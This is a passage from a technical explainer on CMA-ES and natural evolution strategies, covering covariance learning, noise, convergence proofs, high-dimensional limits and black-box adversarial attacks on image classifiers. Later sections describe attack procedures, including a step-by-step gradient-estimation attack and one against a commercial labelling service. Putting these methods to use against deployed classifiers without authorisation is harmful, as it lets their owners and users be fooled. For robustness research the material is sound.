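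The program still has to rank the six tied candidates. Toure and colleagues break ties by the order of sampling, so the candidate drawn first counts as the best. If the program had drawn the candidates from worst to best, the centre would have moved to (4.97, 0.67), where the hidden value of *f* is 36, compared with 25 at the start. Over many generations, the centre moves at random until a candidate crosses the edge of the plateau.

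The sample code in Hansen's tutorial enlarges σ when the best candidate ties with the one 70 percent of the way down the ranking. With two variables, this multiplies σ by about 1.7. Larger steps can move the search off a small plateau, but in an image attack that caps every pixel change at ε, they soon reach that limit.

Rounding can also turn a graded score into a plateau. If a service reports probabilities to two decimal places, every candidate with *p* above 0.995 scores 1.00. The raw scores behind the probabilities would still separate these candidates. If the service returns only labels, the attacker needs a different fitness function, such as the distance to the original image, compared only among images that the network already misclassifies.

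### Learning curvature from ranked steps

Ranking the candidates shows which steps were better, and the covariance matrix *C* accumulates this information into an estimate of the function's shape. For a smooth function, the Hessian *H*, the matrix of second derivatives, describes this shape. Its diagonal entries give the curvature along each variable, and its off-diagonal entries show how the variables interact.

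The quadratic function *f*(*x*) = ½*x*ᵀ*Hx* has gradient *Hx*. Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse Hessian and moves by −*H*⁻¹*Hx* = −*x*, which reaches the optimum in one step. Quasi-Newton methods estimate *H*⁻¹ from a series of gradients. Hansen compares the way CMA-ES adapts *C* to this estimation, although CMA-ES uses only ranked steps.

The ideal *C* for a quadratic function is a multiple of *H*⁻¹ because of what happens under the change of variables *v* = *H*^(1/2)*x*. The function becomes ½*v*ᵀ*v*, which has spherical contours, and a step drawn from N(0, *H*⁻¹) becomes a step drawn from N(0, *I*).

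A matching *C* helps most when variables interact. Rotating the example function by 45 degrees gives

*f*(*a*, *b*) = 13*a*² − 24*ab* + 13*b*².

At (1, 1), *f* is 2. Changing only *a* or only *b* can lower it to 1.92 at best, but moving both together towards the origin lowers it to 0. Separate step sizes for *a* and *b* would not help, because the function is equally sensitive to each, but CMA-ES can tilt its cloud of samples along the diagonal.

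The condition number of *H*, its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest, measures how badly scaled a quadratic function is. *Convergence analysis of CMA-ES* (Gissler, 2024) shows runs on functions with condition numbers from 1 to a million. CMA-ES took a little over 250 generations to reach a value near 10⁻¹⁴ on the best-scaled function and a little over 600 on the worst-scaled, with most of the extra generations spent learning the function's shape.

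CMA-ES is also affine-invariant. Rotating, stretching or shifting the search space gives an equivalent run if the initial *m* and *C* are transformed to match. In practice the right initial *C* is unknown, so, as Hansen notes, performance becomes uniform across these transformations only after the algorithm has adapted.

CMA-ES learns the shape of the contours of *f*, which determines the inverse Hessian up to a constant factor when *f* is quadratic. *C* doesn't capture the scale of the inverse Hessian, because multiplying *f* by seven multiplies *H* by seven but leaves every ranking unchanged. Cubing a quadratic with a minimum value of zero also leaves every ranking unchanged, so CMA-ES learns the same *C* as before, even though the Hessian at the optimum becomes zero.

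### Natural evolution strategies

Natural evolution strategies (NES) use a gradient, but of a different function. Instead of the fitness at one point, they improve the expected fitness over the whole search distribution:

*J*(θ) = E[*f*(*x*)], where *x* is a random draw from the density *p*(*x* | θ).

Here θ stands for the distribution's parameters, such as its centre and covariance matrix, and higher fitness is better. The expected fitness *J* can be smooth even when *f* is not. Suppose *f* is 1 for *x* above 0 and 0 elsewhere, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump. For a normal distribution with centre −1 and σ = 1, *J* is 0.16, the chance that a sample lands above 0. It rises at a rate of 0.24 per unit as the centre moves right, so its gradient is useful. With σ = 0.1, the chance of landing above 0 is less than one in 10²³ and the gradient is too small to be useful, because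 averaging smooths *f* only over distances comparable to σ.

Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Evolution Strategies*, estimate this gradient from samples. Since ∇*p* = *p*∇ln *p*,

∇*J* = ∫ *f*(*x*)∇*p*(*x* | θ) d*x* = E[*f*(*x*)∇ln *p*(*x* | θ)].

The derivative applies to the density, which has a known formula, and never to *f*. An average over λ samples estimates the expectation. If *x*_k = *m* + σ*u*_k, with *u*_k drawn from N(0, *I*), the gradient with respect to the centre is

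∇_m *J* ≈ (1/(λσ)) × (*f*(*x*₁)*u*₁ + … + *f*(*x*_λ)*u*_λ).

The estimate weights each random direction by the fitness found there. *Accelerating Evolutionary Strategy via Rao-Blackwellizing Realization of Uncertain Input* (Nakashima and Kobayashi, 2026) points out that this makes the estimate sensitive to the scale of *f*. For example, take *f*(*x*) = 100 + *x* with *m* = 0 and σ = 1, where the true gradient is 1. A draw of *u* = 0.5 contributes 50.25 and a draw of −0.5 contributes −49.75, so the constant 100 adds a lot of variance but no information about the gradient.

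A two-point version evaluates opposite candidates and averages

((*f*(*m* + σ*u*) − *f*(*m* − σ*u*))/(2σ)) × *u*

over several draws. The constant cancels exactly, and this pair contributes 0.25. Some image attacks feed estimates of this kind into methods designed for true gradients.

Following the plain gradient of *J* becomes unstable near an optimum, because σ must shrink to locate the optimum precisely, and the size of a typical update grows as 1/σ. Wierstra and colleagues showed this by minimizing *x*² in 1,000 runs with a small learning rate and ten samples per generation. The typical run came close, made a huge jump, and had to start again. Smaller learning rates and larger populations only delayed the problem.

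The natural gradient fixes this by measuring how much an update changes the distribution rather than its parameters. Moving the centre by 1 hardly changes a distribution with σ = 100, but with σ = 0.01 the new distribution barely overlaps the old one. This change is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions. To compute the natural gradient, the algorithm multiplies the plain gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which describes how quickly the divergence grows as the parameters change.

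For a normal distribution with covariance σ²*C*, this multiplies the centre's gradient by σ²*C*. The factors of 1/σ and *C*⁻¹ cancel, leaving a sum of steps *y*_k weighted by fitness. Replacing the fitness values with rank-based weights *w*_i gives the CMA-ES update of the centre. The same steps for the covariance matrix give

*C* ← *C* + *c*_μ(*w*₁(*y*₁*y*₁ᵀ − *C*) + … + *w*_μ(*y*_μ*y*_μᵀ − *C*)).

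Because the weights sum to 1, this is the rank-μ update from the previous section. Akimoto, Nagata and colleagues established this connection in *Theoretical Foundation for CMA-ES from Information Geometry Perspective* (2012), and Ollivier and colleagues derive versions of both CMA-ES and NES from the same principle. The evolution paths and step-size control are additions that use information from earlier generations, which the gradient estimate for a single generation does not contain.

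The rank-based weights also change what the search optimizes. A candidate that scores a thousand times better than the rest can dominate an average of raw fitness, but CMA-ES gives it only the usual weight for first place. Meunier and colleagues describe CMA-ES as optimizing a quantile of the objective, meaning it looks for regions where a larger share of samples would rank among the current best.

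### Why a gradient may be missing

When a company keeps its classifier private, an attacker can estimate the gradient from queries or compare candidate inputs without using a gradient. The attacker can also train a substitute network and use its gradient to build an adversarial example that may also fool the real network. According to Meunier and colleagues, methods that estimate the gradient from queries outperform this transfer approach.

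Sometimes the function has no useful gradient even for someone with full access. If a program rounds its inputs, applies a threshold or returns only a label, its output stays constant and then jumps as the input changes.

Some defences against adversarial examples make the gradient useless to an attacker, deliberately or by accident. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest eighth before the network sees the image. Tiny changes to most pixels now have no effect, so the gradient is zero and an attack that follows it makes no progress. The network may look robust, but it is no less sensitive to changes that survive the rounding. A pixel at 0.55 rounds to 0.5, while one at 0.58 rounds to 0.625. With ε = 0.05 and evenly spread pixel values, an attacker can push about 80 percent of pixels across a rounding boundary, and each crossing changes the network's input by 0.125.

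Evaluators run gradient-free attacks on defended networks as a check, even when they have the network's code and parameters. An attacker with full access has more information than one who can only send queries. If the gradient-free attack finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed under the same limit on pixel changes, the gradient attack failed because of its method, and the claim of robustness is wrong. A failed gradient-free attack is much weaker evidence that the network is robust, since the search may have been too short, used steps too small to cross the rounding boundaries, or had too many variables to handle.

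When the objective includes a whole training run, the main obstacle to using a gradient is the computation and memory it takes. Training is a long series of differentiable updates, so in principle the chain rule gives the effect of a changed training image on the final network. But the calculation has to go back through every update, storing or recomputing the network at each step, and small errors can grow along the way. CMA-ES avoids this calculation because it needs only each candidate's final score.

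### Noisy scores

Noise affects CMA-ES by putting candidates in the wrong order. If the noise is normally distributed and two candidates differ in true fitness by one standard deviation of a single evaluation, evaluating each once gives the wrong order 24 percent of the time. Averaging four evaluations of each reduces this to 8 percent but takes four times as much computation.

Noise usually becomes a bigger problem as the search progresses. Take the function *x*² + *y*² with noise of standard deviation 0.1. At a distance of 3 from the optimum with step size σ = 1, the candidates' true values typically differ by about 6, so the noise hardly matters. At a distance of 0.1 with σ = 0.05, they differ by about 0.01, so comparing two candidates is little better than guessing. The search can therefore find the right region but not the precise optimum.

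If the ranking is completely random, the expected position of the centre does not change between generations. Hansen designed *C* and ln σ to have this property as well, so that noise alone does not push the search towards divergence or an early stop. He suggests that a controlled bias towards larger steps can be appropriate on noisy problems, though this makes it harder to decide when to stop.

Using extra evaluations to enlarge the population is often better than re-evaluating the same candidates. A larger population averages ranking errors over more selected steps while exploring new points. It also supports larger steps, which make the true differences between candidates bigger relative to the noise. According to Toure and colleagues, progress per evaluation on the sphere function stays close to its best value as the population size λ grows, as long as λ remains moderate.

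Hansen describes a related option of moving the centre by only a fraction *c*_m of the weighted average step. The best σ then grows in proportion to 1/*c*_m, so the candidates spread further apart while the centre moves about as far as before.

Repeated evaluations make more sense when the steps cannot grow, for example because a cap on pixel changes keeps all the candidates close together. They also help at the end of a search, when choosing among the few remaining candidates. The best single score is likely to be partly luck, and a fresh evaluation gives a fairer estimate. Noise from random training seeds makes both situations common when scoring requires retraining.

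### What the convergence proofs cover

Experiments showed that evolution strategies converge linearly long before mathematicians could prove it for CMA-ES. Most of the proofs study the distance from the centre to the optimum *x*\* divided by the step size:

*z* = (*m* − *x*\*)/σ.

Suppose that moving all points toward the optimum by the same factor never changes which of two points is better. A search at distance 1 from the optimum with σ = 0.1 then behaves like one at distance 0.001 with σ = 0.0001, so *z* follows the same random rule at every scale. If *z* settles into a stable distribution, the distance to the optimum must shrink or grow at the same long-run rate as σ, given by the average change in ln σ.

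Toure and colleagues used this method for strategies that average several selected candidates but keep the cloud of candidates round. They proved that these strategies converge or diverge at a constant rate, but needed simulations to find out which. The theorem does not show how the rate depends on the number of variables, and it excludes functions with more than one optimum.

In 2024, Gissler proved that CMA-ES, with its covariance matrix *C* adapting, converges linearly on the sphere. He then used affine invariance to extend the proof to every ellipsoidal function, with the same long-run rate. He also proved that, on these functions, the expected value of *C*, after rescaling, approaches a multiple of the inverse Hessian. *Convergence Analysis of the Hessian Estimation Evolution Strategy* (2020) had already shown that the matrix converges in this way for a related algorithm that estimates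 curvature directly.

Gissler's proof covers a version of CMA-ES without evolution paths and requires suitable parameter settings. *Irreducibility of nonsmooth state-space models with an application to CMA-ES* (2024) includes the paths, but its result, a constant long-run rate, depends on the algorithm's normalized state settling into a stable distribution. *Operator Calculus for Population-Based Optimization* (2026) gives conditions under which an idealized, continuous version of CMA-ES converges. Applying this result to the real algorithm, which takes finite steps, also requires a bound on the approximation error.

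The newest proof allows functions with many optima. *Linear convergence of evolution strategies to local minima* (Gissler, 2026) considers a local minimum where the function is smooth and curves upwards in every direction, and assumes nothing about the function elsewhere. If the search starts close enough to that minimum with a small enough σ, it converges linearly to it with a probability as close to 1 as desired. The probability can't reach 1 because a step drawn from a normal distribution always has some chance of leaving the neighbourhood of the minimum.

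This theorem applies to a strategy with a round cloud, no evolution path, a small learning rate for the centre and heavily damped changes in σ. No proof yet covers the complete CMA-ES with its default settings on a general function, let alone on the noisy results of training a network.

The 2026 theorem applies equally to good and bad local minima, so a search that starts near a bad one with small steps will probably stay there. Gissler's test runs on the Rastrigin function, which is bowl-shaped with regularly spaced dips, converged at the same predicted rate to the global minimum and to a worse one nearby. Larger populations and restarts make finding the best solution more likely but don't guarantee it. This may not matter for adversarial examples, because any image that fools the network within the allowed limits is a success. For corrupted training data, the search can find a harmful pattern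 without showing whether a much more harmful one exists.

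## How many dimensions can CMA-ES handle?

The number of variables CMA-ES can handle depends mainly on how many evaluations it can run. With the default settings, learning the full covariance matrix *C* takes roughly 2*n*² evaluations for *n* variables, so 1,000 evaluations are enough for about 20 variables, and 100,000 for about 220. CMA-ES still runs with more variables, but *C* stays close to its starting value, and the search behaves much like a simpler evolution strategy that samples with equal spread in every direction. Even a small CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 variables, so a search over images usually needs a simpler form of *C* or a way to reduce the number of variables.

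### Memory, computation and learning time

Many image classifiers take colour photographs of 224 × 224 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, *n* = 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528. The matrix *C* has *n*² entries, about 22.7 billion. At 8 bytes each in double precision, they take up 181 GB. Because *C* is symmetric, a program could store only half of it, but the matrix of eigenvectors used for sampling takes up another 181 GB.

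Computation per sample also grows with *n*², because drawing a candidate means multiplying a random vector by an *n* × *n* matrix. The program must periodically recompute the eigenvectors too, which takes on the order of *n*³ operations. Hansen recommends doing this only after *C* has changed noticeably, about every 21 generations for a CIFAR-10 image, which reduces the average work per candidate to the order of *n*². His timing formula for a 2.5 GHz Pentium 4 gives 0.28 seconds per candidate for a CIFAR-10 image and 11 minutes for the larger photograph. Modern processors are much faster, but the larger image still takes about 2,400 times as much work. Generating a candidate can easily take longer than querying a trained network, though for small images it adds little to the time of a training run.

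The number of evaluations needed to learn *C* is a more basic limit, because faster hardware doesn't reduce it. For a CIFAR-10 image, the default population size is λ = 28 and the effective number of selected candidates is μ_eff = 8.1. The formulas from Hansen's tutorial then give these learning rates:

*c*₁ = 2/((3,072 + 1.3)² + 8.1) ≈ 0.00000021

*c*_μ = 2(8.1 − 2 + 1/8.1)/((3,072 + 2)² + 8.1) ≈ 0.00000132

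In the basic update, each generation multiplies the old covariance matrix by 1 − *c*₁ − *c*_μ. The initial matrix, which describes a round cloud, therefore keeps 37 percent of its weight after 1/(*c*₁ + *c*_μ) generations, or about 650,000. At 28 candidates per generation, this takes about 18 million evaluations. The table gives the same calculation for other sizes.

| Variables | Example | λ | Size of *C* | Generations | Evaluations |
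|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | | 10 | 800 bytes | 28 | 280 |
| 100 | | 17 | 80 kB | 1,200 | 21,000 |
| 784 | Handwritten digit, 28 × 28 pixels | 23 | 4.9 MB | 52,000 | 1.2 million |
| 3,072 | CIFAR-10 image | 28 | 75 MB | 650,000 | 18 million |
| 150,528 | 224 × 224 colour photograph | 39 | 181 GB | 1.1 billion | 44 billion |

In all but the smallest case, this comes to about four evaluations for each separate entry of *C*. Larger populations allow higher learning rates and so reduce the number of generations, but the number of evaluations stays about the same. They therefore help when many evaluations can run in parallel, but not when the total number of evaluations is fixed.

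Raising the learning rates directly also has limited potential. Hansen describes a rate of about μ_eff/*n*² as rather conservative when *n* is large, but finds that μ_eff/*n*^1.5 is slightly too high for the algorithm to remain stable. Even at that unstable rate, a CIFAR-10 image would need about 590,000 evaluations. The best safe exponent is an open question.

A search can make progress long before it has learned *C*, especially if the function is fairly well scaled, but its speed still depends on *n*. Even on the sphere function, at the rate mentioned earlier (a factor of 1.28 per *n* evaluations), getting ten times closer to the optimum takes about 9*n* evaluations, or 28,000 for a CIFAR-10 image and 1.4 million for the larger photograph. An attack on a trained network may need far fewer, because it does not have to find the optimum precisely.

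### Learning one direction quickly

The evolution path can learn a single dominant direction much faster than these figures suggest. Hansen reports that on functions shaped like a long, straight valley, where *C* needs only one long axis, CMA-ES can learn a nearly ideal matrix in a number of evaluations proportional to *n* rather than *n*².

The path averages many moves of the centre, so it follows the valley more accurately than any single step does. For a CIFAR-10 image, steady movement can make the path up to 39 times longer than under random selection. The rank-one update uses the square of the path, so this adds about 1,500 times as much variance in that direction. If the movement stays perfectly steady, the variance along the valley doubles in roughly 4,000 generations, including the time the path takes to build up. This takes about 120,000 evaluations, compared with 18 million to learn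 the whole matrix.

This shortcut only helps if a few directions need much longer steps than the rest. If hundreds of directions all need different step lengths, one path cannot represent them all at once, and the search has to rely on accumulating selected steps, which is slower.

### Where the high-dimensional claim comes from

Chaudhury and Yamasaki, who used CMA-ES to corrupt training images, write that it "has been shown to work well in high-dimensional problems". They cite *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which CMA-ES helps train an agent to drive a simulated racing car.

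The agent has three parts. One neural network, with 4,348,547 parameters, compresses each video frame into 32 numbers. Another, with 422,368 parameters, predicts how those numbers will change. Gradient descent trains both networks. CMA-ES trains only the third part, a controller that turns their outputs into steering, acceleration and braking. Each of the three actions is a weighted sum of 288 inputs plus a constant, so the controller has 3 × 288 + 3 = 867 parameters, about 0.02 percent of the agent's total.

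In *World Models*, another account of the same work, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) say they deliberately kept the controller small. They chose CMA-ES because it is known to work well for "up to a few thousand parameters". The driving results fit that description. The agent averaged 906 over 100 random tracks, above the 900 needed to solve the task. A second controller, with a hidden layer and 1,443 parameters but no access to the prediction network, scored 788.

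In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, the search used 64 candidates per generation and scored each one by its average reward over 16 drives. At this population size and with the default learning rates, fully learning *C* for 867 parameters would take about 1.4 million candidates, or 23 million drives. The agent's success therefore probably didn't depend on a fully learned matrix.

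The cited work supports using CMA-ES with around a thousand variables when it is practical to run many evaluations. It doesn't support using CMA-ES on every pixel of an image, especially when each evaluation requires training a network.

### A test with more than 30,000 variables

In *EvoGrad*, Kfir, Sarafian and colleagues (2026) compared CMA-ES with their own method on much larger problems. EvoGrad trains a small neural network to predict the objective's gradient from nearby evaluations, then follows the prediction. It also runs CMA-ES on the same samples and gives more weight to the regions that CMA-ES favours. A second version, EvoGrad2, adds an estimate of curvature.

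On a standard set of test functions with 2 to 640 variables, CMA-ES solved 61 percent of the problems. A variant that confines the search to a small region around the current point solved 74 percent, but its success rate still fell above 40 variables. EvoGrad2 solved 95 percent. CMA-ES did better with few evaluations, but the EvoGrad methods overtook it at around 8,000. A search that trains a network for every candidate may be too slow to reach that number.

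Kfir and colleagues then attacked image classifiers, searching over more than 30,000 variables for a small change that would fool the network. They report that CMA-ES alone did not converge to a satisfying adversarial example:

| Method | Classifier accuracy | Mean squared change to the image | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.02 | 0.05 | 20 minutes |
| EvoGrad | 0.02 | 0.001 | 6 hours |
| EvoGrad2 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 7 hours |
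| CMA-ES, then EvoGrad | 0.02 | 0.001 | 3 hours |

Classifier accuracy was equally low for every method, so CMA-ES apparently fooled the network too, but with a change 50 times larger by this measure. It also stopped after 20 minutes, while the other methods ran for hours. Starting EvoGrad from the CMA-ES result halved EvoGrad's running time.

Kfir and colleagues were testing their own rival method and did not include any CMA-ES variants made for large problems. Their results are good evidence that ordinary CMA-ES has trouble making fine adjustments to tens of thousands of variables, but they don't show how a version with a simpler covariance matrix would have done.

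### Simpler forms of the covariance matrix

The simplest remedy is to keep only the diagonal of *C*. Raymond Ros and Nikolaus Hansen proposed this method, known as sep-CMA-ES, in 2008. For a CIFAR-10 image, it reduces the number of separate entries to learn from 4.7 million to 3,072, which permits much higher learning rates. Storage and computation per sample grow in proportion to *n* instead of *n*². Meunier and colleagues recommend it for attacks on images because full CMA-ES becomes "catastrophically slow in high dimension". They also argue that the full matrix is better for precise attacks if running time doesn't matter, only the number of queries. But their largest budget was 100,000 queries per image, which is enough to learn a full matrix for only about 220 variables.

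But a diagonal matrix cannot tilt the cloud of samples, which is why sep-CMA-ES failed on the rotated ellipsoids mentioned earlier. On images, it can learn to change some pixels more than others, but not to brighten or darken a whole patch at once.

VD-CMA adds one direction to the diagonal. Its matrix has the form

*C* = *D*(*I* + *vv*ᵀ)*D*,

where *D* is a diagonal matrix and *v* is a single vector. The algorithm learns 2*n* numbers, and the cloud can stretch along one direction that combines many variables. This is enough for a tilted valley with one long axis, but not for a function with several tilted axes of different lengths. In tests by Loshchilov, Glasmachers and Beyer (2017), in *Limited-Memory Matrix Adaptation for Large Scale Black-box Optimization*, VD-CMA could not solve some of the rotated functions efficiently.

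Loshchilov and colleagues propose a method with more directions, LM-MA-ES. It builds on MA-ES, a version of CMA-ES that works with a matrix *M* in place of the square root of *C* and performs about equally well. To draw a step, MA-ES multiplies a random vector *z* by *M*. LM-MA-ES never stores *M*. It keeps a small set of vectors *m*₁, *m*₂ and so on, starts with *d* = *z*, and applies each vector in turn:

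*d* ← (1 − *c*_j)*d* + *c*_j*m*_j(*m*_jᵀ*d*)

The number *m*_jᵀ*d* measures how far *d* already points along *m*_j. Adding that multiple of *m*_j lengthens the step along it if *m*_j is long. Each vector is a fading sum of the centre's past moves, much like an evolution path. The first covers about the last *n* evaluations, and each of the others covers four times as many as the one before. The search can therefore learn some directions quickly while keeping others stable.

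The number of vectors is 4 + floor(3 ln *n*), the same as the default population size. For the 224 × 224 photograph, this is 39 vectors, and applying them takes about 2,000 times fewer multiplications than applying a full matrix. But the cloud can be stretched along at most 39 directions and stays round in all the others. LM-MA-ES also leaves out the rank-μ update, so it doesn't use information about how the selected candidates in a generation differ from each other.

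### Benchmark results for LM-MA-ES

Loshchilov and colleagues tested LM-MA-ES on six standard functions with 128 to 8,192 variables, running each search until the function value was within 10⁻¹⁰ of the optimum. They ran MA-ES with its full matrix on the same functions, but only up to 1,024 variables. LM-MA-ES often needed fewer evaluations than MA-ES, especially with many variables. It always finished faster, in some cases 100 times faster.

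They also compared LM-MA-ES with LM-CMA-ES, an earlier method that stores a similar number of vectors. As the number of variables grew, LM-MA-ES did better on two functions and worse on the Cigar, which has one long axis. None of the six functions is noisy or has many local optima, so the results give little evidence of how LM-MA-ES would handle the noisy scores that come from training networks.

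The same paper includes an attack on a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees and has no useful gradient. The forest had 1,000 trees and correctly classified 9,721 of 10,000 handwritten digits. For each of those 9,721 digits, both methods had 1,000 evaluations to find a nearby image that the forest would misclassify.

| | MA-ES | LM-MA-ES |
|---|---|---|
| Images misclassified | 6,152 (63%) | 6,321 (65%) |
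| Images on which it reached the better score | 2,550 | 7,171 |
| Total time on a laptop | 7 hours | 2 hours |

These images have 784 pixels, so 1,000 evaluations make about 44 generations. At the default learning rates, that replaces less than 0.1 percent of the initial matrix. Loshchilov and colleagues call learning a full 784 × 784 matrix from so few evaluations "a hopeless undertaking". The experimental results are consistent with the calculation, since MA-ES was barely better than a simple evolution strategy that adapts only its step size.

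LM-MA-ES did learn something about the function's shape in that time. In the paper's example, its changes to the image include a distinct bright patch, while the simple strategy adds only random noise. But the success rate rose by only two percentage points, so most of these images were easy to attack without learning the function's shape.

### Searching a coarser grid

Another approach is to reduce the number of variables before the search starts. CMA-ES chooses one change for each square of a coarse grid over the image, instead of one for each pixel, and every pixel in a square changes by the same amount.

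Dividing a 224 × 224 photograph into squares of 32 × 32 pixels gives a 7 × 7 grid. With three colour values per square, the grid has 147 variables instead of 150,528, and learning a full covariance matrix takes about 44,000 evaluations rather than 44 billion. Because the learning time grows with *n*², reducing the number of variables by a factor of 1,024 reduces the number of evaluations by a factor of about a million.

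A coarse grid works if the useful changes are similar across neighbouring pixels. Meunier and colleagues, who used such grids in their attacks, cite an earlier observation that the gradient of an image classifier tends to be correlated between nearby pixels. A coarse change can therefore follow much of the gradient. They also found that convolutional networks are easy to fool with random noise on a grid of the right size.

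But a coarse grid limits the search to images made by adding uniform squares. If the best change depends on differences between neighbouring pixels within a square, no number of evaluations will find it. A simpler covariance matrix doesn't have this limit, because it restricts only the shape of the cloud, and the centre can still move to any image. Starting with large squares and dividing them later reduces the problem but makes the search larger.

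The same idea works without a grid. The variables could control smooth waves across the image, or the position and colour of a few pixels. A small number of variables must describe changes that are likely to work, and choosing them requires some knowledge of the problem.

For the 224 × 224 photograph, the options compare as follows:

| Method | Storage for the shape of the cloud | Directions in which the cloud can stretch |
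|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 181 GB | Any |
| sep-CMA-ES | 1.2 MB | Individual pixel values only |
| VD-CMA | 2.4 MB | Individual pixel values and one combined direction |
| LM-MA-ES | 47 MB | Up to 39 combined directions |
| CMA-ES on a 7 × 7 grid | 0.2 MB | Any pattern of uniform squares |

### Evolution strategies with billions of parameters

One result seems to contradict these limits. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used an evolution strategy to fine-tune every parameter of language models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, with only 30 candidates per generation. Earlier studies had used 10,000 or more per generation for networks with at most a few million parameters.

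The method does not learn a covariance matrix, which for one billion parameters would take 8 billion GB. It adds independent normal noise of the same fixed size σ to every parameter, measures the reward *R* of each altered model, and updates the parameters θ by

θ ← θ + α × (1/30) × (*Z*₁ε₁ + … + *Z*₃₀ε₃₀).

Here ε_k is the noise added to candidate *k*, *Z*_k is its reward after subtracting the generation's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and α is a learning rate. This is a simplified natural evolution strategy with a round cloud. The program stores only the random seeds and regenerates the noise from them when it needs it.

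Qiu and colleagues tested the method on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target value. They compared it with PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning methods that use gradients to make rewarded answers more likely, and gave every method the same number of training evaluations. The table shows accuracy in percent for three of the seven models. For GRPO, it shows the better of two settings.

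| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The evolution strategy raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points across all seven models, compared with 17.9 for PPO and 21.4 for GRPO. Qiu and colleagues used the same evolution strategy settings for every model but tuned the reinforcement learning methods separately for each.

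*Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same laboratory, extended the method to 32 billion parameters. It let models make several attempts at each mathematics problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. On a set of school-level problems, the evolution strategy typically matched reinforcement learning at two attempts and beat it with more. With only one attempt, reinforcement learning tended to do at least as well, so the evolution strategy's large advantage on Countdown does not carry over to every task. But the experiments confirm that a round cloud can improve models with tens of billions of parameters.

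Qiu and colleagues suggest that the small population may work because language models have a low intrinsic dimension, meaning that changes in relatively few directions are enough to fine-tune them. They present this as a question for future research.

A simplified case shows why it would help. Suppose the reward depends on only 100 directions among a billion. Noise in the other directions doesn't affect the candidates' scores, so with a fixed σ, the search moves within the 100 important directions exactly as it would if the others did not exist. Because the cloud is round, the important directions can be any combinations of parameters, and nobody has to identify them. In a real model the other directions do affect the reward somewhat, so σ and α have to be small enough that random changes there do little damage.

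Default CMA-ES would benefit much less. Its learning rates for *C* depend on the total number of variables, so they would be tiny even if only 100 directions mattered. Its step-size rule measures the length of the evolution path in all directions, so random movement in the unimportant directions would obscure the signal from the important ones. Researchers who have applied CMA-ES to language models have kept the search small. Qiu and colleagues list one study that tuned 325 parameters in a model's last layer and another that tuned up to 1,600 parameters in a small added component.

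## How are evolution strategies used to find pixel changes that fool a trained network?

An attacker who uses an evolution strategy and can see an ordinary image classifier's probabilities usually needs only a few hundred queries to make it give some wrong answer. An attacker who sees only the predicted class needs thousands of queries to shrink the change until it is hard to see. Nearly all of these searches have too many variables and too few queries to learn a full covariance matrix. Their success depends more on other choices, such as a coarse grid, a good starting point and the population size.

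### Turning probabilities into fitness

With score-based access, where the attacker sees the network's probabilities or raw scores, the usual fitness is the cross-entropy, the same loss that developers minimize in training. The attacker maximizes it:

*F*(τ) = −ln *p*_y(*x* + τ), where no entry of τ is larger than ε in absolute value.

Here *p*_y is the probability that the network gives to the correct class *y*. If a change lowers this probability from 0.9 to 0.3, the fitness rises from 0.11 to 1.20. An untargeted attack succeeds when any wrong class gets the highest probability. A targeted attack maximizes ln *p*_t for one chosen wrong class *t*, which is much harder on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Most of the experiments below use ε = 0.05, about 13 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

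The search also has to stay within the limit ε. Some attacks clip every value to between −ε and ε. Meunier and colleagues instead search over numbers *v* of any size and set τ = ε tanh(*v*), where tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1. This avoids the repair problems described earlier, but a change of exactly ε would require an infinite *v*. Since the best changes tend to lie at or near the limit, a search that occasionally takes a very long step has an advantage.

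### Estimating a gradient from 50 queries

One early approach used natural evolution strategies (NES) to estimate the gradient and then passed the estimate to an ordinary gradient attack. Measuring the gradient one pixel value at a time takes two queries per value, or 536,406 for a colour image of 299 × 299 pixels. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used 50 queries per estimate. Each step of their attack works as follows:

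1. Draw 25 random directions *u*, and query the network at *x* + σ*u* and *x* − σ*u* for each, with σ = 0.001.
2. Combine the 50 probabilities into a two-point gradient estimate of the kind described earlier.
3. Change every pixel value by 0.01 in the direction given by the sign of the estimate, and clip the result to ε.

The gradient estimate is very rough. With 25 random directions in 268,203 dimensions, it is almost perpendicular to the true gradient (the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.01). The attack works because small gains accumulate over many steps. On Inception v3, a standard ImageNet network, it succeeded on 99.2 percent of 1,000 images with randomly chosen target classes, using a median of 11,550 queries, or 231 gradient estimates.

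When the attacker could see only the top class and its probability, the median rose to 49,624 queries and the success rate fell to 93.6 percent. In this version the search starts from a picture of the target class and moves step by step towards the original image while keeping the target label. Ilyas and colleagues used it on Google's commercial image-labelling service, which returned scores for only some of its labels. They produced a picture that looked like a group of skiers but received the label "dog" with a score of 91 percent. This attack allowed changes of up to 0.1, twice the usual limit.

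### CMA-ES on a grid of squares

The first attacks with CMA-ES used small images. In *Evolution Attack On Neural Networks*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2019) compared CMA-ES with a genetic algorithm and two other evolution strategies on handwritten digits. Their fitness function combined the network's loss with a penalty for the size of the change. Each search continued until it fooled the network, so they judged the methods by how closely the final image resembled the original. CMA-ES performed best.

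Meunier and colleagues moved to ImageNet by searching over a coarse grid. A grid of 50 × 50 squares with three colours has 7,500 variables. The table shows their results on Inception v3 with ε = 0.05 and limits of 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones. The parsimonious attack, the strongest earlier method they tested, sets every change to either +ε or −ε.

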